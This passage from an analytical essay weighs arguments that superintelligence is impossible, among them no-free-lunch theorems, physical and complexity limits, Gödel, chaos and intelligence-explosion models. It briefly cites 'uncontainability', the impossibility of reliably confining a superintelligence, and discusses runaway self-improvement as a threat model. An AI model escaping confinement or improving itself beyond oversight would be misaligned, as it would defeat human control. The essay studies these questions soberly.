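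Yann LeCun, who co-wrote the paper, had already put the case more bluntly on a podcast. According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, he said that there is "no such thing as general intelligence", because people use the term to mean human-level intelligence and human intelligence is highly specialised. Demis Hassabis replied on X in December 2025 that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. Hassabis conceded the practical point of the theorem, that any finite system has to specialise to some degree in the kind of problem it is learning. But he argued that a general system can in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He said that brains and today's large AI models are in this respect approximately Turing machines, which are idealised computers that can carry out any computation with unlimited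 time and memory.

LeCun's side answered with a counting argument. Goldfeder and colleagues write that even if brains are approximately Turing machines, real brains have finite memory, time and attention, and can represent only an "infinitesimal fraction" of the possible functions.

Even with very small pictures, brains could perform only a tiny fraction of all possible sorting tasks. A grid of ten by ten squares, each black or white, can show 2^100 different pictures, or about 1.3 × 10^30. There are therefore 2^(1.3 × 10^30) ways to sort these pictures into "yes" and "no", and each is a different task. Suppose a complete description of a brain took 10^18 bits, a round number I chose to be very large. There could then be at most 2^(10^18) different brains, which together could perform at most that many of the tasks. Written as a decimal, their share of all the tasks would begin with nearly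 4 × 10^29 zeros.

The arithmetic is right, and it would give much the same result for any machine anyone could build. A computer with a million times as many bits as the brain would also cover only a tiny share of the functions. But that share could include everything the brain can do and far more, so the count can't show that machines are limited to human-level ability.

Hassabis is right to separate "general" from "universal", but his point about Turing machines is weaker than it looks. A cheap programmable calculator could also compute anything computable if it had unlimited time and memory, and nobody would call it intelligent. People want to know how well a system performs with the resources it has, and LeCun has the stronger argument on that question. But his conclusion is about humans. He says that "we suck" at chess because our memory is too small for the search it requires, which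 leaves room for a system to play better than humans do.

### An average over worlds where nothing can be learned

Any claim about actual machines drawn from the theorem depends almost entirely on the assumption that all targets are equally likely. Suppose there are a hundred kinds of berry instead of three, and the first 99 have all turned out to be edible. Two worlds remain, they are equally likely, and the chance that the last berry is edible is still one half. However many berries a learner tests, the results are never evidence about the untested ones, so all learners are equally good. Sterkenburg and Grünwald cite a 1995 analysis by Rao and colleagues, who described such a world as a uniformly random universe in which learning is impossible.

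Wolpert uses the equal weighting as a tool for comparing algorithms and doesn't claim that we live in such a universe. He writes that readers should "in no sense" take the theorems as advocating that weighting. His more general result is that an algorithm's performance depends on the match between the algorithm and the world. To calculate that performance, we multiply the probability P(f) that the world presents each possible problem f by how well the algorithm does on it, and add up the products.

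Suppose berries tend to be alike, so that the worlds yes-yes-yes and no-no-no each have a probability of 1/4 and the other six have 1/12 each. The extrapolator is right in both of the likelier worlds and in two of the others, so its probability of being right is 1/4 + 1/4 + 1/12 + 1/12 = 2/3. The contrarian is right in the remaining four, which gives 1/3. Even this mild regularity makes the extrapolator twice as likely to be right as the contrarian.

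Wolpert replies that pointing out that the real world isn't uniform doesn't tell anyone which algorithm to use, and that all algorithms come out equal again if we average over every possible P(f) instead of every possible f. Sterkenburg and Grünwald answer that this only moves the assumption up a level, because it treats every P(f) as equally likely. They see no more reason to accept that than to accept the original weighting, and they think the burden is on Wolpert to justify it.

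Wolpert's favourite illustration compares two scientists. Both hold back part of their data and test several methods on it, but the first chooses the method that predicts it best and the second chooses the one that predicts it worst. Averaged over all possible targets, the second does as well as the first. Wolpert argues that preferring the first scientist rests on an assumption about the world that everybody makes but nobody has managed to write down. This is a modern form of David Hume's problem of induction, the problem of justifying the belief that the future will resemble the past without assuming it in the argument. It is a serious philosophical problem, but anyone who treats it as a reason to expect AI to fail should, for consistency, have the same doubts about medicine and tomorrow's sunrise.

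The theorem also applies to people. A person who sees two berries and guesses the third is following one of the 16 rules, or switching between them, and is right in half the worlds. If the theorem showed that no machine could do better than a human, it would also show that no doctor could do better than a coin flip and no adult better than a baby.

Even if human reasoning isn't an algorithm, the no-free-lunch theorem doesn't show that machines are more limited than people. Sterkenburg and Grünwald note that the formal results cover only well-defined rules for getting from data to conclusions, and perhaps not everyday human reasoning. But in a uniformly random world, the third berry is edible half the time whatever the first two were like, so a guess is right half the time however it was made. To put people above machines, a critic would need a separate argument that people can do something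 no computer can, such as Landgrebe and Smith's.

### How far real problems are from random ones

Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, measured how much real data differ from what a random universe would produce. They used Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that produces the data. Legg and Hutter used the same measure to weight environments. A short program can produce data with a pattern, but almost never random data. The chance that a random string of bits can be produced by a program at least 20 bits shorter than the string is at most about one in 520,000.

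They then proved their own no-free-lunch theorem, which shows that the difficulty comes from random labels. If the labels in a dataset are random, using a model to predict them almost never shortens their description by more bits than it takes to describe the model. For example, listing 100 million random yes/no labels takes 100 million bits. Ignoring some very small terms, a model that takes a million bits to describe can shorten that list by at most about one per cent. With enough random labels, any model of fixed size does hardly better than guessing.

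Real labels can often be compressed. The researchers trained neural networks on several tables of data and two standard image collections, then counted the bits needed to store each network together with corrections for its errors. For most of the tables and both image collections, the total was much smaller than the plain list of labels, which would be almost impossible if the labels were random.

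A general system would gain little from patterns in data if every field had its own kind of pattern. To test this, Goldblum and colleagues gave image-recognition networks tables of data on subjects such as airline delays, turning each column into a pixel. The arrangement of the pixels meant nothing, yet the networks still predicted well. A bias towards simple explanations accounted for nearly all of this success. GPT-3, an early large language model, had the same bias. It gave exponentially lower probabilities to number sequences that needed longer formulas, and the bias was stronger in larger versions of the model. Even untrained language models gave higher probabilities to simple sequences.

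The evidence is biased towards problems with patterns, because people collect datasets about questions they expect to have answers. This hardly matters for judging superintelligence, because the tasks in its definition are human tasks, which people chose in much the same way. Wolpert also objects that any argument from simplicity assumes a particular P(f), one that favours short programs. He is right, but Goldblum and colleagues don't deny the theorem. They use measurements to argue that its equal weighting doesn't describe the problems anyone faces.

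They also tested the idea that a human expert has to choose the right specialised tool for each problem. If an automatic procedure tries 100 million models on 20,000 held-back examples and keeps the best, they calculate a probability above 99 per cent that the winner's error on new cases will be within 3.4 percentage points of its error on the held-back ones. They acknowledge that trying 100 million models would be wildly impractical, but the calculation shows that a system can choose its own specialised model from an enormous range without badly misjudging how well it will do on new cases.

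### Better learners without a best one

Sterkenburg and Grünwald state a weaker result that holds without the equal weighting. For any algorithm that works from data alone, there is a situation in which it does badly and another such algorithm does well. In the berry example, the extrapolator fails in the world yes-yes-no, where the contrarian succeeds. Every learner therefore needs an **inductive bias**, a set of assumptions that lets it generalise from the cases it has seen to those it hasn't, and it will do badly where those assumptions are false.

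No system can therefore be the best at every conceivable task, but one system can still be better than another. Sterkenburg and Grünwald describe proofs by Gordon Belot that, in certain prediction settings, for every learner there is another that does well wherever the first does and in further situations too. Superintelligence, as the Statement defines it, only has to be much better than people at the tasks people do. Yampolskiy (2017) similarly replies in *The Singularity May Be Near* that solving problems no computer can solve in general is "not a requirement to qualify as superintelligent".

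The need for an inductive bias does suggest a more modest and more plausible argument for human advantage. Evolution spent hundreds of millions of years fitting animal brains to the physical world, which would explain why robots still struggle with things any cat can do, as LeCun often points out. Machines may need a lot of data or clever design to make up for that head start. People had no such advantage in chess and protein folding, which our ancestors never had to do, and machines have overtaken them in both. Goldfeder and colleagues treat the missing assumptions as something engineers can supply, and suggest that systems could acquire general knowledge of the world by learning from unlabelled data. Whether this will work for every human task is an open engineering question that theorems about averages don't settle.

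The theorems may matter more for the condition that would end a ban than for the ban's target. *Impossibility Results in AI* (Brcic and Yampolskiy 2021) lists both theorems, along with the unpredictability of superhuman AI, among the limits on induction, the step from a finite number of observations to a general rule. A developer who has watched a system behave well in ten thousand tests and expects it to behave well in the next situation is guessing from past cases. Such a guess can be a good one, as it is when engineers test an aircraft, but only because they have good reason to think that later flights will resemble the tests. Before scientists could agree that a superintelligence was safe, they would have to agree on a similar assumption about how it would be used, and more tests alone wouldn't provide it.

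## Do physics and computational complexity cap intelligence near the human level?

Physics and mathematics limit what any machine can do, but no known limit would keep every machine near the human level. To prove superintelligence impossible, a critic would have to show that some limit lies just above human ability on nearly all the tasks people do. The limits from physics are far above what the brain can do. Others, such as the unpredictability of the weather, stop people and machines at about the same point, but only on some tasks. A few critics argue that machines can't even equal people, but their premises are much less secure than the theorems they rely on.

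### The most computation that matter and energy allow

To judge how far a physical limit is from the human level, we need to estimate how much computing the brain does. Hutter gives a range of 10^15 to 10^16 arithmetic operations a second. The estimates behind it come from counting neurons and synapses, scaling up simulations of small pieces of brain, and comparing speech-recognition software with the part of the brain that handles hearing. In a 2020 report for the funder Open Philanthropy, Joseph Carlsmith thought that 10^15 operations a second would more likely than not be enough to match the brain's performance, and that more than 10^21 was unlikely to be necessary.

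Three physical limits come up most often. In the table, c is the speed of light, h is Planck's constant, k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature above absolute zero.

| Limit | What it forbids | Highest rate it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Bremermann (1962) | Processing more than mc²/h bits a second with a mass m | 1.4 × 10^50 bits a second for 1 kg |
| Lloyd (2000) | Passing through more than 4E/h distinct states a second with an energy E | 5.4 × 10^50 operations a second for 1 kg |
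| Landauer (1961) | Erasing a bit without giving off at least kT ln 2 of heat | 7 × 10^21 erasures a second for 20 watts at room temperature |

Hans Bremermann and Seth Lloyd both start from the energy contained in matter, E = mc². In quantum mechanics, a system needs a minimum time to change from one clearly distinct state to another, and more energy shortens that time. Lloyd imagined a one-kilogram computer that used all its mass as energy for computing. It would be a plasma at about a billion degrees, which makes it impractical, but by Hutter's figures it would be more than 10^34 times as fast as the brain.

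Rolf Landauer's limit, which is closer to engineering, is the minimum energy needed to erase one bit. At a room temperature of 300 kelvin, that is 1.38 × 10^-23 × 300 × 0.693, or about 2.9 × 10^-21 joules. The brain runs on about 20 watts, or 20 joules a second. At room temperature, a device using the same power could erase at most about 7 × 10^21 bits a second.

That is roughly a million times Hutter's figure for the brain, but it counts bit erasures, while Hutter's figure counts arithmetic operations. One operation on an ordinary chip switches thousands of transistors and may erase a bit at many of them. If each operation erases 10,000 bits, the 20-watt device could do 7 × 10^17 operations a second, which is still 70 to 700 times Hutter's range. If Carlsmith's 10^21 were the right figure, 20 watts wouldn't be enough at 10,000 erasures per operation, but 29 kilowatts would, and a single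 rack of current AI servers can draw more than that.

A machine can also use far more power than the brain's 20 watts. A data centre that draws 100 megawatts uses as much power as five million brains. Engineers could reduce the minimum heat by cooling the machine, and Charles Bennett showed in 1973 that a computer can in principle avoid nearly all erasure by running its steps reversibly. Present chips are far from the limit in any case. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, draws up to 700 watts and does about 10^15 low-precision operations a second, so each operation uses about 240 million times Landauer's minimum for one bit.

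The speed of light limits how large a machine can be before its parts take too long to communicate. But a signal in optical fibre crosses a 300-metre data centre in about 1.5 microseconds, while a fast nerve impulse takes about 1.5 milliseconds to travel 15 centimetres. The computer scientist Toby Walsh, a sceptic about runaway growth in AI, writes in *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (Walsh, 2016) that physical laws will limit any thinking machine, but that the limits for electronics are probably much higher than the biological and chemical limits on brains.

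### Tim Dettmers and the end of cheaper chips

Engineers may never get near those limits. In *Why AGI Will Not Happen*, Tim Dettmers argues that they will soon stop making useful progress towards them. Chips have become very efficient at arithmetic but not at moving data to where the arithmetic happens, because the resources needed rise steeply with distance. Memory now takes up almost all the area of a chip. A manufacturer could easily build a chip that does 10^19 operations a second, but the memory could not supply data fast enough for it to run at that speed.

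Dettmers also argues that in any field, steady improvement takes exponentially growing resources. For years, exponential improvement in graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that train most AI models, offset this for AI developers. Dettmers thinks that GPU performance per dollar peaked around 2018 and that manufacturers have since relied on one-time improvements, such as faster memory and shorter number formats. They went from 16-bit to 8-bit and then 4-bit numbers, and he sees no worthwhile step after that. Better ways of connecting chips within a rack might help until 2026 or 2027. He therefore gave scaling "maybe one, maybe two more years".

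A hypothetical example shows why the price of computation matters so much. Suppose each fixed gain in ability takes ten times as much computation as the last, and a developer spends $1 billion today. If chips stop improving, the next three gains cost $10 billion, $100 billion and $1 trillion, and soon after that nobody can pay. But if the computation a dollar buys doubles every 1.7 years, the developer can wait 5.6 years and get the next gain for $1 billion.

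Epoch AI divided the computing power of all the AI chips sold each quarter by the money spent on them, from the start of 2023 to the end of 2025. It found that performance per dollar grew by an average of about 49 per cent a year after inflation, doubling every 1.7 years. The figure was nearly flat until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. Nvidia's GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as the P100 did in 2016 but delivers about 200 times the performance, or about 37 times the performance per dollar.

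These figures are hard to reconcile with a peak in 2018. Epoch's measure multiplies the number of operations by the length of the numbers, so switching to shorter numbers doesn't by itself raise a chip's score. But the measure uses the peak speeds on specification sheets and leaves out how fast memory can supply the data, which is the bottleneck Dettmers has in mind. The figures refute his claim that improvement had already ended, but one successful generation of chips doesn't show that improvement will continue.

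Dan Fu, who works on the low-level software that runs AI chips, replied that developers waste most of the hardware they already have. According to Together AI's *Research POV* (2025), a summary of his essay, leading training runs often use only about 20 per cent of their chips' theoretical capacity, and running a finished model often uses less than 10 per cent. Fu's employer rents out computing power, so he has a financial interest in the answer, but his point is reasonable. Perfect use of the chips in training would give a one-time gain of at most fivefold. Fu also notes that current models were trained on older chips, so the effect of the newest ones has yet to appear.

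Dettmers and Fu debated the question on The MAD Podcast's *The End of GPU Scaling?* (2026). Dettmers still emphasized the resources needed to move data, and Fu still pointed to unused hardware capacity, but they agreed that AI agents, which carry out tasks with software tools, were already very useful.

Dettmers's own research shows that AI can also progress without better chips. *My Journey Towards Coding Agents* (Dettmers, 2026) describes his work with a small open model that could fix almost none of the real software bugs in SWE-bench, a standard test. Much of the trouble was that the model miscopied the names of functions. When his software matched each wrong name to the nearest real one, the score rose to 7 per cent. Making sure that the model's commands ended properly raised it to 14 per cent, and further repairs brought it to 24 per cent, close to the 25 per cent that OpenAI's much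 larger GPT-4o scored at the time. Dettmers accepts that better software could come to matter more than scale, and warns that expensive data centres would then become a liability. Such a shift would also make superintelligence harder to police under the ban that Miotti and others support.

Dettmers applies the same physical reasoning to brains. He argues that diet fixes how many neurons an animal can support, that cooking let our ancestors support more, and that a pregnant woman couldn't supply enough energy for her own brain and her baby's if human brains were any larger. If he is right, human intelligence was limited by the energy a body can get from food. That would be a reason to expect the human level to be a poor guide to the limit for machines, which can draw power from a grid.

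### Hard problems and good enough answers

Computational complexity theory is the study of how quickly the work needed to solve a problem grows as the problem gets bigger. A salesman who has to visit 10 cities and return to the first can choose among 181,440 routes. With 60 cities there are about 7 × 10^79, roughly the number of atoms in the observable universe. Finding the shortest route is an **NP-hard** problem, which means that an efficient method for it would also give an efficient method for every problem whose solutions are easy to check. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists, though nobody has proved it.

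Faster machines help little with problems like this. If each extra item doubles the work, a computer a million times as fast can handle only about 20 more items in the same time, because 2^20 is about a million. Walsh argues from this that even exponential improvement in AI would not be enough to solve the hardest problems. He adds that no amount of improvement would make undecidable problems decidable. No single procedure can always answer these problems correctly, and one example is whether an arbitrary program will ever stop running.

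But NP-hardness describes the worst case. If the experts' conjecture is right, no efficient method gives the exact answer for every possible map. Most maps aren't worst cases, and a delivery firm would be happy with a route slightly longer than the best one.

A simple method always finds a route at most twice as long as the shortest one. It starts with the shortest network of roads that connects all the cities, which is easy to find. The best round trip must be at least as long as this network, because deleting one leg leaves a set of roads that still connects every city. Walking along each road in the network once in each direction is therefore at most twice as long as the best trip. Skipping cities already visited and going straight to the next can only shorten the walk, and it leaves a valid route. Cleverer methods do much better. On a map of 1.9 million places around the world, the computer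 scientist Keld Helsgaun found a tour within 0.05 per cent of the shortest possible.

On that task, a superintelligence could hardly improve on existing software. For other problems, such as finding the largest group of people in a network who all know each other, even a rough answer is hard to guarantee. Walsh concludes that a superhuman intelligence couldn't solve some classes of problem well, even approximately. But people can't solve them either, and in 2016 Walsh himself expected superhuman AI within 30 or 40 years.

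### A proof about learning to be human

A more ambitious argument uses complexity theory to challenge how developers build AI. In *Reclaiming AI as a theoretical tool for cognitive science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) claim to prove that creating systems with human-like or human-level cognition is "intrinsically computationally intractable". If they are right, no developer could create such a system by training a model on examples in any realistic amount of time, and today's systems would be what they call "decoys".

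Their proof concerns an engineer who can collect as many examples of human behaviour as she likes. Each example is a pair (s, b), where s is a situation and b is something a person did in it, and the pairs come from a probability distribution D. She has to find a program A, no longer than some fixed length, such that

Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s| / |B| + ε(n)

where B is the set of all possible behaviours, B_s is the set of human-like behaviours in situation s, and n is the size of the description of the situation. The fraction is the chance of getting a human-like behaviour by picking at random. If there are 1,000 possible replies to a remark and 10 are human-like, random choice succeeds 1 per cent of the time, and the program only has to beat 1 per cent by a margin ε(n). The margin can be small, but it must not shrink too fast as situations get more complicated. The engineer's method even counts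 as a success if it finds such a program only some of the time.

The proof compares this with Perfect-vs-Chance, a problem that theorists already know to be intractable. The task is to look at random examples of an input x and a yes/no label y and decide whether some short, efficient program predicts every label correctly or no short program predicts them noticeably better than a coin toss. One of the two is guaranteed to be true.

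If the engineer had an efficient method of learning human-like behaviour, we could give it the examples from Perfect-vs-Chance, with x as the "situation" and y as the "behaviour". With only two possible behaviours, chance is one half. If a perfect program exists, the method should find a program that beats one half by the margin ε(n). If no short program beats chance, the method can't find one. We then test the program it returns on new examples. With a margin of one percentage point, 40,000 examples are plenty to distinguish 51 per cent from 50. The method would therefore solve Perfect-vs-Chance efficiently, which is supposed to be impossible, so no such method exists.

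Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, accepts this reasoning for one version of the problem but points out that it is the wrong version. D starts as the distribution of what people do in real situations, but in the reduction it becomes any distribution that a computer can sample efficiently. A method that learns human behaviour may fail completely on the labels in Perfect-vs-Chance, because those labels needn't resemble anything a person would do. The proof shows only that no method can learn every efficiently computable pattern from examples, which computer scientists have known in outline since the 1980s.

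Guerzhoy shows that the proof, if it worked, would also rule out things computers already do. Nothing in the mathematics refers to people, so we could replace "human behaviour" with "labels on photographs" and conclude that no computer can learn to sort the photographs in ImageNet, a standard collection. Computers have done this well since 2012. The same argument would also imply that no computer can learn to tell whether a picture is brighter or darker than average grey.

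The mistake resembles the one in the no-free-lunch argument, since human behaviour has much structure that arbitrary patterns lack. A chess player's moves, for example, obey the rules of chess. Neerlandistiek (2024), a Dutch website, reported van Rooij's theorem with the qualification that it holds "without additional assumptions on the class of models", but every learning system that works relies on such assumptions.

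A defender could reply that people can follow almost any set of instructions, so some of what they do must be as hard to learn as anything else. For example, a person with a pencil can encrypt a message, and nobody can learn to predict the result without the key. Guerzhoy answers that people have small working memories and need to write down the intermediate steps, so the task might be learnable if the data included those steps. If the examples leave out the key, a learner's failure is unsurprising and unimportant. He also suspects that someone has probably already written programs for the very complicated procedures that people carry out.

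He doesn't claim to have shown that human-like AI is possible. A valid proof that it is impossible could still exist, but it would first require a mathematical description of human behaviour, which nobody has. Even then, the theorem would only cover imitating humans. Modern chess programs can train by playing against themselves, without human games, and they beat the best human players with moves that people find strange. A superintelligence could likewise be bad at passing for human.

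### Gödel's theorem and the human mathematician

The philosopher J. R. Lucas argued in 1961 that minds can't be machines, and the physicist Roger Penrose revived the argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989). Both start from Kurt Gödel's 1931 incompleteness theorem. Let F be any set of axioms and mechanical rules rich enough for arithmetic. Gödel showed how to write an arithmetical sentence G that amounts to "F does not prove this sentence". If F is consistent, meaning it never proves a contradiction, then F can't prove G, so G is true.

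Suppose a mathematician reasons the same way as some machine, and let F be the machine's rules. Lucas and Penrose say the mathematician can see that G is true, although F can't prove it. The mathematician can therefore do something the machine can't, and since this holds for any F, they conclude that no machine can equal a mathematician.

The standard reply, from the philosopher Hilary Putnam, is that the mathematician has proved only that G is true if F is consistent, which F can also prove. To assert G outright, she would have to know that F is consistent. But people often hold contradictory beliefs, and if F is a complete description of her own reasoning, with all its unnoticed errors, she has no way to know that it is consistent.

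The philosopher C. H. Whiteley applied the same trick to a person with the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence". Everyone else can see that it is true and say so, but Lucas can't say so without contradicting himself, and this doesn't make them cleverer than Lucas.

If Lucas and Penrose were right, some human insight would be beyond any ordinary computer. Penrose thought the brain might use physical processes that no computer can simulate, but if so, engineers might one day build machines that use them too. A computer could also still outperform people at almost everything, since hardly any human work depends on recognising Gödel sentences. In their survey of impossibility results for AI, Brcic and Yampolskiy list several related results in logic. They also list "uncontainability", the impossibility of reliably confining a superintelligence, which supporters of a ban would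 count in their favour.

### Chaos, forecasts and complex systems

In a **chaotic system**, such as the weather, tiny differences in the starting conditions grow exponentially. If e is the error in the first measurement and the error doubles every τ days, then after t days it is e × 2^(t/τ). A forecast becomes useless when the error reaches some level E, which happens after

t = τ × log₂(E / e)

days. If we make the first measurement a million times more accurate, we divide e by a million and add τ × log₂(1,000,000) to t. That is 19.9τ, or about twenty doubling times. With a doubling time of two days, instruments a million times better would add forty days to the forecast. A further million-fold improvement would add only another forty.

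In the real atmosphere, better measurements extend forecasts by less than this, because errors in small eddies double much faster than errors in large storms and spread upwards to them. Edward Lorenz, the meteorologist who founded the modern study of chaos, argued in 1969 that there might therefore be a fixed limit to how far ahead weather can be forecast, however good the measurements. Meteorologists usually put this limit at around two weeks. Errors in the orbits of the inner planets, by contrast, take about 3.5 million years to double, so the same twenty doublings would take 70 million years.

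More intelligence does little to improve forecasts of systems like the weather, because they are limited by missing information about the present. This limit should make us doubt stories in which a superintelligence plans years ahead and foresees every human reaction. But it doesn't keep machines at the human level, because people can't forecast past it either and often fall far short of it. A planner can also manage without long forecasts by checking results and correcting course, as a cyclist does with every wobble.

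Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith make a broader claim about complex systems in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*. A complex system, in their sense, is chaotic, but it also has energy constantly flowing through it, parts and interactions that can change, and parts that behave differently in different contexts. They count the mind as such a system, so they think engineers could never model it well enough to build one. In their view, machine learning doesn't help because it needs examples that are representative of what comes later, and a system that keeps changing doesn't supply them.

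Landgrebe and Smith are right that nobody can predict a particular person's thoughts in detail. But engineers can build a machine without a detailed model of the system it interacts with. Nobody can calculate the exact path of the turbulent air around a wing, but aircraft fly because the averages are predictable enough. Similarly, engineers train an AI model by adjusting it until it performs well, without first writing down equations for the brain. Landgrebe and Smith's point about examples is stronger, since a system trained on the past may well fail when circumstances change. But people also learn from a past that doesn't represent the future, and a machine that kept learning would be in the same position.

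Conversation was one of their main examples. They argued in 2022 that machines would not master human language, because each remark changes the context for the next. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, cognitive scientists in San Diego, asked people to hold two five-minute text conversations, one with a person and one with a machine, and say which was which. When the researchers told OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to play a particular kind of person, participants took it for the human 73 per cent of the time. Passing as human for five minutes doesn't show mastery of language, but it is much more than their argument would lead anyone to expect.

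### How far below the ceiling people are

Hutter takes seriously the idea that intelligence has a maximum. In noughts and crosses, a player who never makes a mistake can't be beaten, and more intelligence can't improve on that. Chess also has a perfect strategy, but finding it by checking every line of play to the end would take an enormous amount of computation. Hutter thinks there might be enough matter in the universe to build a perfect chess player, though probably not a perfect Go player. On the universal intelligence scale that he and Legg defined, his idealised agent AIXI has the top score, which no real machine can reach.

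People can play noughts and crosses perfectly, but in chess they fall far short of the best possible play. Magnus Carlsen's highest rating was 2882, and the best programs are rated above 3600 on computer rating lists. The two scales aren't strictly comparable, but taken at face value, a gap of 700 points means that Carlsen would score about two points in a hundred games against one of them. Go players didn't know how much better Go could be played until DeepMind's programs beat the best of them in 2016 and 2017. Ke Jie, then the top-ranked player, wrote that after thousands of years of practice humans hadn't reached even the edge of the truth about Go.

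Both games have fixed rules and perfect information, so a program can practise millions of times, which nobody can do with diplomacy or running a company. Hutter considers where humans stand in general but admits he can't settle the question. He writes that people may already be "near-optimal goal achievers", and that even a machine with enormous computing power would be more intelligent than us but still comprehensible. He doubts this, because people are cleverer than dogs, and dogs than worms, and he sees no good argument that the series should stop with us. Walsh is more neutral. He sees no reason to think that human intelligence is close to the limit, and little reason to think that the limit must be far above it.

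Walsh is right that logic alone doesn't settle the question. But the definition of superintelligence covers essentially all cognitive tasks, so anyone who claims it is impossible has to show that a substantial share of those tasks have a ceiling near the human level. The tasks where people are known to be near the maximum are mostly easy ones like noughts and crosses, or ones like long-range weather forecasting that everybody does badly. We can infer little from them about whether people are near the maximum in medicine, programming or persuasion.

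A small lead can also matter a great deal. Hutter compares it to a sport in which a split second decides who wins everything. And a ceiling on the quality of decisions wouldn't limit their speed. Walsh objects that a dog that thought faster still wouldn't play chess. That is true, but a dog is a poor comparison for an expert. A system only as good as the best specialist in each field, but a thousand times as fast, would finish a year of a specialist's round-the-clock work in under nine hours.

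## Can an intelligence explosion be ruled out, and does a ban depend on one?

Nobody has ruled out an intelligence explosion, although sceptics have found a gap in Good's argument for one. Whether an explosion happens depends largely on how quickly AI research gets harder, and researchers have only rough and conflicting estimates of that. The case for banning superintelligence doesn't depend on the answer, because ordinary research might also produce superintelligence, only more slowly. The answer does affect how long governments can safely wait before acting.

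### The gap in Good's argument

Good argued in 1965 that a machine that surpassed everyone at every intellectual activity would also design better machines than people can, and that there would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion. The first claim is sound, but the second doesn't follow from it. If people designed the first such machine, it could presumably design a better one, but Good gave no reason to think that the improvement would be large or quick, or that the next machine could repeat it. Suppose the first machine scores 100 on some scale of ability, its successor scores 110, and each later generation gains half as much as the one before. Every machine would then design a better one, but none would reach 120.

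Walsh uses this kind of arithmetic to argue that a machine could improve itself an infinite number of times and still end up only modestly cleverer. Yampolskiy correctly answers that shrinking gains can also add up without limit, as in the series 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 and so on. But this series grows very slowly. Its total passes 5 after 83 generations and 10 after 12,367, which would take about seven years and about a thousand years at one generation a month. For an explosion, later generations would also have to arrive faster and faster.

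David Chalmers's argument for an intelligence explosion relies on his "proportionality thesis", which holds that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. His evidence was that a fairly small advantage in design ability let Alan Turing invent the computer, while an average person would have invented nothing important. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, objects that this is a single observation from the earliest days of computing, when easy discoveries were still available. He adds that Chalmers conflates intelligence with design ability. Many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent, yet they couldn't have designed what he did.

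Walsh makes a similar point about machines, that being good at a task is different from being good at getting better at tasks. He considers this one of the strongest arguments against runaway growth. When he wrote in 2016, neural networks had become much better at recognising speech, but people had made every improvement to the learning algorithms. Yampolskiy replies that a superintelligence would by definition beat people at AI research as well, so it would improve its successors if improvement were possible at all. This reply applies only once a superintelligence exists, and it doesn't show how a weaker system would become one. Yampolskiy still calls the objection probably the strongest of Walsh's six, since nobody knows how much improvement is possible.

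### Chollet, Yudkowsky and the inventor of AI

François Chollet's 2017 essay against an intelligence explosion contains a better argument than the no-free-lunch theorem. He argues that no individual could build an AI system from scratch, because doing so depends on language, mathematics and computers that billions of people developed over thousands of years. A machine somewhat cleverer than one person would therefore be no more able than one person to design its own successor.

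Eliezer Yudkowsky answered Chollet point by point in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit he founded. Yudkowsky has been among the best-known proponents of the idea of an intelligence explosion. He argues that people differ from each other far less than they differ from chimpanzees, so the cleverest human is a poor guide to what a machine could do. Nobody could reinvent Go alone and then beat masters who had learned from centuries of other people's games, but DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero did so in three days by playing against itself.

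AlphaGo Zero refutes the general principle that a single system can't surpass what a civilisation has accumulated, but it is weaker evidence about AI research. Testing an idea for a better training method requires training a model, which takes more time and compute than a practice game of Go. AlphaGo Zero also didn't invent its own learning algorithm, and Yudkowsky grants that its rapid progress involved nothing like a self-improving machine.

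Chollet also argues that self-improving systems are already common and don't explode. Better robots build better robots and investors reinvest their profits, but something else always becomes a bottleneck. Science gets more and more resources, yet he thinks its progress is roughly linear, with physics advancing about as much from 1950 to 2000 as from 1900 to 1950. Yudkowsky replies that world economic output has grown exponentially, so bottlenecks don't always keep growth linear. Hutter cites the economist Robin Hanson's estimates that the economy doubled every 250,000 years before farming, every 900 years after it, and every 15 years in the industrial era. Growth rates have jumped before, but two jumps are weak evidence about whether AI will cause another.

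Yudkowsky largely accepts Chollet's description of science in recent decades but blames human bureaucracies, which he wouldn't expect to hold back a single unified machine. He gives no evidence for that. He also imagines AI researchers whose brains run a thousand times faster while they use the same computers, and suggests that progress might be 50 times faster. The number is only an illustration, but in choosing it he concedes that bottlenecks could absorb most of the gain. His disagreement with Chollet is over how much they would absorb.

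### How much harder each doubling gets

Hutter quotes a 1996 argument by Yudkowsky that makes an explosion look inevitable. In the argument, computing speed doubles every two years of research. Once human-level AI systems do the research, the first doubling still takes two years, but the researchers then run twice as fast, so the next takes one year, then six months, then three, and infinitely many doublings take four years in total.

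This assumes that each doubling takes the same amount of work as the last. Bostrom's best-known model in *Superintelligence* rests on an equivalent assumption. In that model, as Thorstad reports it, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold by 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18. Thorstad thinks the assumption is wrong because good ideas usually become harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond, where the easiest fish are caught first.

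A simple model allows for this. Let S be the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much AI work a given set of chips can do, and let R be all the research effort so far. Both start at 1, and

S = R^r

The exponent r, the **returns to research**, is the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative effort. Now suppose that AI systems do all the research on a fixed set of chips. When their software becomes twice as efficient, twice as much research gets done each month, so the growth rate of S is

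g = c × S^(1 − 1/r)

where c is a constant. If r is above 1, the exponent is positive and growth speeds up as S rises. If r is below 1, growth slows down. At r = 1.2, each doubling of efficiency takes 1.78 times as much work as the one before. There are twice as many AI researchers to do it, so it takes only 89 per cent as long, and the growth rate rises by about 12 per cent. At r = 0.7, each doubling takes 2.69 times as much work, which is too much for a doubled workforce, and the growth rate falls by about 26 per cent.

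The table assumes that the first doubling takes a year. A thousandfold gain is ten doublings.

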